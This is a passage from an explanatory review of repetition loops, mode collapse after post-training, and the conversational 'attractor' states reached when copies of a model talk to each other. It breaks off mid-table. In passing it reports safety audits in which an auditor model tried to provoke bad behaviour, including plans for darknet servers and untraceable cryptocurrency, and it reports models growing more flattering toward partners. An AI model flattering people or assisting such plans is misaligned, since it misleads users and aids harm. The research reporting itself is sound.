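| Data records, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Data records, Llama3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated revision, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision, Llama3.2-1B | 94.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

H2O made loops slightly more common in the revision task. That makes sense if a looping model attends mostly to the repeated text, because H2O then keeps the copies and deletes the rest.

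Timing also mattered. Pruning the cache throughout the output, without waiting for signs of a loop, reduced the loop rate only from 100% to 79.8%. Using the top token's probability as the only warning sign reduced it to 35.4%. The rate didn't fall further partly because predictable formatting also triggered the guard.

These figures probably overstate how well LoopGuard would work in ordinary use. The tests counted an output as a loop only if it was repetitive and ran almost to the length limit, and LoopGuard monitors two of the measures used to judge repetitiveness. The tests covered only very small models, and Xu and colleagues didn't report whether the data records were correct. They note that LoopGuard may miss loops whose wording keeps changing.

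On another test, which asks questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. But the answers in this test are usually a few words long, and LoopGuard can't act during the first 64 tokens of output, so the result is weak evidence that a model can lose part of its cache midway through a long task and still finish it well.

### What developers recommend

Developers of open reasoning models mostly recommend random sampling. According to Ginart and colleagues, both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops. Qwen's instructions for Qwen3 (2025) warn against greedy decoding in its reasoning mode and recommend a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. If the model still loops, they suggest a presence penalty of up to 2, but caution that a high value can make the model mix languages and perform slightly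 worse.

A repetition penalty can make a model mix languages. If the model has already used the natural English word, a word with the same meaning in another language is a new token and carries no penalty.

Ginart and colleagues say that recent chat models from the leading companies mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, and they credit better training. They also report that leading models still loop occasionally in products such as the programming tool Cursor.

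### Which remedies treat the cause?

How to stop a loop depends on why the model loops. If the cause is the search for the most probable text, as it mostly seems to be for GPT-2, random sampling addresses that cause directly.

In reasoning models, sampling often treats only the symptom, because it doesn't make the model better at a step it can't work out. A repetition penalty can stop the model from writing the same sentence again, but the model may then make the same mistake in different words. Better training on the difficult step would address the cause, though a loop detector would not measure that improvement.

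LoopGuard's results help separate what starts a loop from what keeps it going. Deleting the copies usually let the model continue, which supports the view that repeated text in the context sustains a loop. But LoopGuard had to intervene 4.8 times per output on average, so whatever led the model into repetition was evidently still there after the copies were deleted.

Unlikelihood training removed one cause of loops and made them rare, but it left self-reinforcement in place. DITTO reduced self-reinforcement directly. Cardoso and colleagues didn't report testing their models for self-reinforcement, so the models may have learned to avoid starting loops while remaining just as likely to get stuck once one starts.

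## Is mode collapse after post-training the same failure?

Mode collapse after post-training is mostly a different failure from a repetition loop. It is a loss of variety across separate outputs, so a model can have it without repeating anything within a single output. The two are similar in that a few continuations take up most of the probability. But in a loop, the text the model has just written makes further repetition more likely, and separate requests usually share no such text.

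In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small, recent models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model five short requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including these two, "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appears in 88.3%. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Someone who asked for only one story could not notice the repetition.

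Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the chance that two characters, picked at random from a model's stories, share a first name. If $c_i$ of the $N$ characters have name i, that chance is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Across 20 models it averaged 7.3%, about what one would get by drawing every name from a hat with 14 names in it.

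### An early account and its correction

The term "mode collapse" became common for language models after *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, often with token probabilities above 99%. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

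Janus also rewrote some answers partway through and let the model continue. The model usually worked the change into the text and then returned to nearly the same ending.

The post's original title blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Janus later learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for text-davinci-002 and added a correction. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, and that this model showed more collapse than one trained with RLHF.

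The post also contains a much-repeated anecdote, which Janus heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a model to score well on a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued then led to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model abandoned the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further, and the prompts all came from a collection of fiction. The account is second-hand and gives no counts. If accurate, it shows that a reward can determine what a model gets stuck on, even when the stories have nothing else in common.

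### Where the variety goes

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF leaves a model's output less varied than supervised training on example answers does. Later work has found that the training data matters as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. (DPO is direct preference optimization.)

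| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety during supervised training on the output of just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The assistant started from that narrowed model and regained some variety from a broader set of examples, then lost it again during DPO. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model reduced variety only slightly.

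Some of this loss is desirable, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions. For stories, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' versions to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the tuned versions were much more alike.

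In the reasoning model's stories, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A count of repeated n-grams, the usual test for loops, could therefore fall while mode collapse gets worse.

### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extended the question to similarity between models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each request, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform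 Yourself."

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

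Much of the measured similarity, though not all of it, therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. When Jiang and colleagues used min-p sampling to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The critics also disputed the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% used a river. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. One answer dominated and the others were rare, which doesn't show that the answers were more varied. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers, so the models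 may be either imitating a human habit accurately or exaggerating it.

### A taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of mode collapse to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favor typical text, a model that learns from their ratings will favor it too.

To see how strong the effect can be, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of a whole response y to some prompt, and let $q(y)$ be the response's true quality. Suppose the reward also includes a bonus for typical text:

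$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Training looks for the distribution π that earns the most reward while staying close to the base model. The coefficient β sets how much closeness counts:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Combining the two sums gives

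$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It is greatest when that divergence is zero, so the best π is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the reward turns the typicality bonus into an extra power of $\pi_0$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

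Among responses of equal quality, the last factor is constant and cancels out. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β, which is equivalent to sampling whole responses at a temperature of β/(α + β).

Suppose a base model answers a request for a coffee joke with one stock joke 2% of the time and with each of 980 others 0.1% of the time, and all are equally funny. The stock joke is 20 times as likely as any other. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the stock joke becomes 400 times as likely and its share rises to 400/(400 + 980), or 29%.

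| α/β | Power | Equivalent temperature | Share of requests that get the stock joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 99% |

Lowering the temperature of each token can make the stock joke almost disappear, whereas sharpening whole responses makes it the most common by far. If the stock joke begins with "A" and the other 980 all begin with "Why", a token temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of starting with "A" from 2% to 0.04%, because the program sharpens the choice of first word before it gets to any particular joke.

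This difference may help explain why raising the token temperature does little to fix mode collapse. When Janus raised it to 1.4, text-davinci-002 gave much the same answers about bugs, and at 1.9 its text soon turned into nonsense.

### How much does this account explain?

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

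However, quality includes more than correctness. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the estimated bias could be good judgment. The estimates also can't be put straight into the formula, because they are based on log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

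A preference for typical text also can't explain a loss of variety that occurs before a model trains on preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the loss came in supervised training, which lowered the score from the base model's 45.4% to 20.8%. Preference training with DPO then lowered it to 10.8%.

Sharpening also can't explain why the tuned model in Janus's test favored 97. Raising probabilities to a power widens the gaps between them but never changes their order, and the base model slightly preferred 42. The two models' rankings of the other numbers also seemed unrelated. The difference between sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses hardly matters here, because a number is such a short answer.

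The lighthouse stories are also evidence against sharpening. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. "Mayor" is more common than "keeper" both in novels and in the web fiction used to train Olmo 3, but "keeper" is more than seven times as common as "mayor" in the generated stories. This evidence is weaker than the random numbers because sharpening can still favor a rare kind of story if its examples are nearly identical, as it does with the stock joke.

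Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's post-training data for a source and found that only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories featured copyrighted characters or adult content. They speculate that models learn to avoid such material and fall back on the small group of harmless stories. In the formula, this effect would be a difference in reward, $q(y)$, rather than a bonus for typical text.

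GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, offer a rival explanation that does not involve the raters. They argue that the training objective itself concentrates the output under common settings, such as a small β. Under the formula, this can happen even when α is zero. With β at 0.05, if one response scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^4$, or about 55. If two correct answers get equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model, so a correct answer that was rare remains rare.

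### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt, a remedy they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one coffee joke, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. They reason that the most typical reply to such a request is itself a varied list. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling and less than a quarter with ordinary requests.

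The stated probabilities may not be the important part of verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well or better. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o had 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the responses they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

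Karouzos and colleagues tested whether removing the reasoning model's chain of thought made its answers more varied. It didn't, and they conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the collapse on their own. The prompting results show that much variety survives post-training, even if an ordinary request doesn't bring it out.

### Why it isn't a loop

A model may name its hero Elias in a thousand separate stories, but when it writes one, the others are normally not in its context. Self-reinforcement and induction heads therefore have no earlier use of the name to copy, and a repetition penalty has none to penalize. The earlier stories don't make the name more likely, whereas each round of a repetition loop makes later rounds more likely.

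The remedies differ too. Mozo Quesada and colleagues varied names across stories by having models write each story with placeholders and then suggest several sets of names with probabilities, from which a program drew one. This cut the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. When the program also counted the names used and favored less common ones, the chance fell by 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%. A fixed list of banned names worked much less well, because the models began to overuse other names.

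Looping and mode collapse can each occur without the other. Base models such as Pythia-1.4B loop without post-training, and the lighthouse stories are fluent from start to finish. Post-training can reduce repetition within an output, as Ivgi and colleagues found, while making separate outputs more alike.

The terms "mode collapse" and "repetition loop" still overlap in the literature. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) uses "mode collapse" for everything from outright looping to a gradual loss of variety. There is some reason to connect the two failures, since a model whose next-token probabilities have become very concentrated is less likely to leave a loop by chance, just as when sampling at a low temperature. Janus noticed that text-davinci-002 copied a summary from its prompt almost word for word where the base model did not,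 and suspected that tuning sometimes strengthens the base model's bias toward repetition.

Mode collapse and repetition loops are also harder to tell apart when two copies of a model talk to each other. A habit that post-training has made common across separate answers then enters the shared context, where each copy can respond to and reinforce it.

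## What do language models converge on when they talk to each other?

A program can make two copies of a model talk by passing each copy's reply to the other as if a user had written it, usually for a fixed number of turns. Without a task, most models settle into recognizable patterns. Some drift into spiritual language and mutual gratitude, while others design procedures, argue, or repeatedly say goodbye.

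### Claude Opus 4

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published with it in May 2025. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many also shrank to emoji, Sanskrit words or blank space. In one example, a copy writes only "[Silence]" after a folded-hands emoji, and the other answers "[Perfect stillness]". Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

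In the card, Anthropic gives the 90% figure only for the talk of consciousness and uses "most" for the later stages, but Ko and Geiping apply the figure to the whole progression.

Anthropic counted the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Conversations containing it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
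| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |

The word "consciousness" came up about three times per turn on average, but a few extreme conversations can dominate such averages. A spiral emoji occurred about 3,000 times in all, or 15 times per conversation on average, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation, which must have come close to a verbatim loop. The emoji did not appear in five out of six conversations.

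When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. That stage therefore depends partly on the program, which keeps prompting the copies after they have run out of things to discuss.

The state also appeared when Claude Opus 4 had a task. In automated safety tests, another model played an auditor and tried to provoke bad behavior. About 13% of these interactions reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns. One began with plans for darknet servers and untraceable cryptocurrency and ended with the character for "emptiness" and a title of the Buddha. However, these conversations also had a fixed length, and an auditor that finished early would start to talk more freely. The 13% may therefore include many cases in which the task was already over.

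Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model to behave this way and had seen no comparable state. In later tests, including Anthropic's own, conversations ended in several other ways.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. All the prompts were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Spiritual bliss occurred in 32% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none of those with models from the 4.5 generation onward.

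The 32% figure isn't directly comparable with the "most" reported for Claude Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic described the state as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which sounds narrower than the earlier description. Some of the quieter endings from 2025, such as exchanges of blank space, seem to belong to a separate category in the newer test.

The later models still got stuck, but in different kinds of loops. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time, and those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. In one, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to stop. One promised not to answer any further symbol, and the other thanked it and said this would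 be the last word, but the conversation continued with a turtle emoji.

The topics also changed from model to model. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, mostly about its own experience, which is a closely related subject. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were about the conversation itself.

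The average number of emojis per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 37 for Mythos Preview. The older models tended to use stars and infinity signs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 waves and thumbs-up signs, and Mythos Preview plants, water and the moon. Anthropic was unsure whether such differences amount to personalities or only to trained habits of style.

A model's replies can decline this way even without a second copy to talk to. When Anthropic had a user repeatedly send Mythos Preview only "hi", the model's replies showed confusion for about seven turns. For the next 50 to 100 turns it wrote entertaining replies, often installments of an increasingly elaborate story. One story followed 11 animals on a quest against a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". After that, its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

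Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on conversations between copies of a model, and neither does Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For the September card, Anthropic still scored "spiritual behavior" in its automated audits, defining it as unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. The score didn't differ meaningfully between the models compared. These audits are only indirect evidence about what two copies would do if left alone together, because each audit pairs a model with an investigator that has a task.

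### Building systems, wordplay and goodbyes

Conversations between models from other companies end in different ways. In February 2026, a researcher had many released models hold 30-turn conversations with copies of themselves. Each model started from the same five open prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant".

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed procedures. In one conversation, two copies kept revising a "Growth Contract" for someone's career. Each asked the other for its job and field, but neither had any, so one eventually picked engineering and proposed projects. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast moved toward mystical and scientific wordplay, such as "HYPERBIGBANG, GOD-BRO!" Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its copies questioned whether their modesty about themselves was a performance, agreed that the conversation had reached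 a natural end, and said goodbye. They then exchanged empty messages until one remarked that the silence had become part of the loop.

Goodbyes were also common elsewhere. One model said goodbye in between 30% and 50% of its turns, and another alternated between "Until then" and "The echo endures" for about the last 12 turns.

A reader objected that the five prompts all had a vaguely "hippie-ish" tone, which could encourage spiritual answers. The researcher had also asked copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. They discussed climbing, then how gyms grade the difficulty of their routes, then how to phrase a remark about grades to a stranger. They ended by repeating "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale." to each other. The prompt changed the subject, but the copies still ended up refining text for someone outside the conversation.

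The researcher then gave GPT-5.2 a new instruction to talk like a person, with a list of nine things it must not do, including designing frameworks, numbering versions and making decision trees. The copies began with a natural exchange about why busy days can feel alike. By turn 22 they had built a decision procedure in which a person would pick one word from each of two lists and receive a ten-minute task. By the last turn they were setting rules for writing a paragraph, including a ban on "maybe" and "probably".

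The model returned to the habit despite direct instructions, which is better evidence of a stable tendency than seeing the same ending several times. But when the researcher combined the ban with a request to talk about climbing, all three conversations stayed on the topic, though they became very technical, tracing how one slipping foot leads to the next failure. A friend who climbs said they sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

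The result also depended on the conversation partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a color called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honor it and performed a rite. Claude then warned that they were only elaborating on their own output, but the conversation still ended with both models repeating that synchroil was at rest. When Grok played a human user who needed help with a spreadsheet, the conversation moved on to fantasy football and video games, written in capital letters and strings of emoji.

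One reader measured repetition by compressing the transcripts. Conversations between different models shrank to between a third and a quarter of their original size. When models talked to themselves, the transcripts shrank to between a ninth and a fifteenth for most leading models, and to less than a fiftieth for the open model Trinity Large. This suggests that talking to a different model makes a conversation less repetitive, although differences in file length could explain part of the gap.

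Readers doubted one of the results for Claude Opus 4.5. Near the end of a conversation, one copy wrote that it had been the human facilitator all along, and the researcher listed this as a possible attractor. A reader pointed out that the message began with the label that Anthropic's chat format uses for the user's turn. The model may have treated the conversation as over and gone on to write the user's next message. The other copy also replied with a question, so the exchange ended there only because it had reached the 30-turn limit. The researcher acknowledged seeing the claim only once. The same reader noticed that the Opus 4.5 copies seemed to write from the start as though both were AIs, and asked whether they had received the same instruction as the other models.

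With only five conversations per model, it is hard to tell a rare outcome from a typical one. When readers ran about 30 conversations with the older GPT-4o, most ended in repeated bullet points about some subject, often a future technology. But another GPT-4o conversation, with a partner that already had a mystical persona, turned into an exchange about stillness and sanctuary. Conversations with the same model can evidently end very differently depending on what is already in its context.

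### Measuring where debates end

In a more controlled setting, Ko and Geiping had two models debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing in favor and one against. The debaters were either the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). An embedding model turned each message into a list of 384 numbers. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for the topic so that the numbers would reflect how the models talked more than what they talked about.

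In self-play, the debates started in much the same region and moved apart as they went on, with each model heading for its own area. Ko and Geiping call these areas basins. To measure how separate they are, let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance from model A's final messages to their center, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between a final message by A and one by B. The basin separation is

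$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

All eight models scored above 1, ranging from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping conclude that each basin is separate from its nearest neighbor. But this measure can't fall below 1. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centers of the two groups, then

$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ gives 1 plus a term that is never negative. Two models whose final messages had the same center and the same spread would score 2, and Grok, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all scored less than that. Scores above 1 are therefore no evidence that the models' basins are distinct. These scores don't show that the basins overlap either, because groups of points in 384 dimensions can be distinct even if their centers are close.

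Other checks give stronger evidence for the basins. The debates still diverged by model when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant". When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates three times, the new runs ended in similar areas. A different embedding model also gave similar results.

### Which model pulls the other?

Mixed play tests whether a model keeps its habits when its partner has different ones. In a one-dimensional embedding, for example, model A might end its self-play debates at 0 and model B at 10, but when they debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 4. A has moved 30% of the way toward B's usual endpoint, so its partnerward pull is 0.3. B has moved 60% of the way toward A's, so its pull is 0.6. The difference, 0.3, is A's dominance over B. The gap between their endpoints has shrunk from 10 to 1, a contraction of 90%.

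In the real debates, the average contraction across 17 pairs was 23.6%. It was highest for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, at 68%, and slightly negative for Grok and Gemini Flash. Some contraction is expected because the last two messages of a mixed debate come from the same conversation, while the self-play endpoints come from separate ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and it dominated every partner. Its margin was 0.54 over Nemotron but only 0.04 over Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, although only one of the reported pairs includes it.

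These numbers may overstate how much models influence each other. If one of a model's self-play debates happens to end at an unusual point, a second run would probably end somewhere more typical, which is probably also closer to the partner's endpoint. The model would then seem to move toward its partner even if the partner had no effect. This apparent shift would be larger for a model whose debates vary more from run to run.

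Models also moved away from the line between the two self-play endpoints, by about 80% of the line's length on average, so a mixed debate doesn't simply end at a compromise between two habits.

The models' behavior gives more direct evidence that they influence each other. Ko and Geiping had the open model GPT-OSS-20B score every message for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Its partners also did this more with Haiku than in self-play. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering.

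Some models agreed with their partners much more than others. In self-play, Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and Grok only 0.12. Grok was also the most negative model and the most likely to rebut its partner. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral opinions whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept its strong support for the proposition.

### Spiritual bliss in other companies' models

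Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen returned to conversations without a task in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026). They ran five 60-message dialogues for each of seven models, with an open-ended prompt and "Hello!" as the first message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six phases, from the opening to "symbolic compression". The last two phases counted as spiritual bliss.

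| Reached spiritual bliss in the first half and stayed | Mostly remained in earlier phases |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | |

The state is therefore not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's training, and it isn't fixed for a given model either. Across the six models other than Haiku, 21 dialogues reached it. At most 20 of those came from the four models in the left column, so at least one came from Grok or GPT-4.1 nano.

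The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that spiritual bliss had disappeared by the 4.5 generation. But the two tests used different prompts, and the dialogues of Lopez-Sola and colleagues may have been longer. The criteria also differed, since Anthropic's description requires a celebratory style, while a calm, meditative exchange is enough for the fifth of the six phases. Sonnet 4.5 was also judging its own conversations, and no human ratings are reported for comparison. Its labels do have some independent support, because the dialogues it labeled as blissful also occupied a different region in an embedding of their messages.

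Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether a finished dialogue affects how a model answers dangerous scientific questions. After talking to themselves, the models that had room to improve gave more safe answers, and the gains were larger after blissful dialogues. But the blissful dialogues came mostly from different models than the other dialogues. Even a conversation about arithmetic made DeepSeek harder to misuse, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the gains.

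### Are these endings attractors?

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from any nearby starting point and then doesn't leave. An exchange that repeats verbatim, such as GPT-5.2's lines about climbing grades, comes close to this definition. A preference for talking about consciousness fits it much more loosely, since the conversation can keep changing while staying on the topic.

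Establishing an attractor requires runs that start from different prompts and end alike. If the runs all start from nearly the same prompt, the model may just be giving its usual response to it, which would be mode collapse spread over 30 turns. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, so its percentages are fairly precise, but every conversation began with a prompt offering the models freedom. Ko and Geiping varied the starting point more, using 20 topics, but they assigned the models a debate.

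A stronger test of convergence would disrupt a settled conversation and check whether it returned to the same pattern. The ban on GPT-5.2's habits is the closest attempt so far, but it applied from the first message rather than after the models had settled. Conversations of fixed length may also end too soon to show where they settle. Claude Mythos Preview took 50 to 100 turns to run out of stories about "hi", so a conversation that looks settled after 30 turns may still change.

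## Does the warm tone of many loops come from the training text?

The training text probably supplies some of the warmth, but the evidence comes from email replies and keyboard suggestions, and nobody has tested the idea on loops themselves. The hypothesis is that people write pleasant things more often than unpleasant ones, so a generator that falls back on likely text produces something pleasant, and repeats it if it gets stuck. This would explain why Chang's QuickType messages kept returning to "I love you" and "a good day".

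### Do people favor pleasant words?

In 1969 Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere use positive words more than negative ones. Their evidence came from small studies in several cultures. Dodds, Clark and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014). They collected the most common words from 24 bodies of text in 10 languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each of about 100,000 words made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5.

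Rare words were almost as positive as common ones. Average happiness fell by only about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. This makes the bias look more universal, but it weakens the link to loops, because preferring common words makes a generator's text almost no warmer. The word "the", for example, is neutral, with a score of 4.98.

The raters also saw each word on its own. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, report an objection from a reviewer of their paper that people may give an isolated word its most positive meaning. If so, part of the bias would come from the rating method.

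Their own results show that single words can mislead. Even in negative reviews of restaurants, hotels, films and scientific papers, positive words outnumbered negative ones, but a sentiment classifier classified 65% of the sentences containing those positive words as negative. Reviewers write phrases like "not great" and "fail to support". A model trained on such reviews learns the whole phrase, so a surplus of positive words in its training text doesn't necessarily make its sentences positive.

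### Why Gmail suggested "I love you"

The best-documented case of a program defaulting to affectionate text is Smart Reply, a Google feature from 2015 that suggests short answers to emails. In Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), Greg Corrado recalled that an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly anything. The system was designed to suggest likely replies, and "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" were all very common, so it defaulted to them when its confidence was low.

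Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe the method. A neural network estimated the probability $P(r \mid o)$ of each reply r to an original message o, and the program looked for the reply with the highest value. If a message gives few clues about the right answer, this probability is close to $P(r)$, the reply's probability across all messages, and the most common replies win. Google's remedy was to divide by some measure of that overall probability:

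$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{P(r \mid o)}{P(r)}$$

Suppose an email announces that a meeting has moved to another room.

| Reply | Probability across all messages | Probability after this message | Score |
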